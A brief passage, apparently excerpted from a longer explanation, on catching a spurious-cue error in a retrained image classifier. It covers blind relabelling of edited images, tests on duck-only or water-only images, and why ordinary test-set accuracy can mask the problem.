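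People can catch this error by labelling a sample of the edited images without seeing the original labels. The retrained classifier also needs to be tested on images that contain only the class or only the suspected cue, such as ducks on grass or water without ducks. Accuracy on an ordinary test set might even rise as the error gets worse, because most photographs of ducks contain water.
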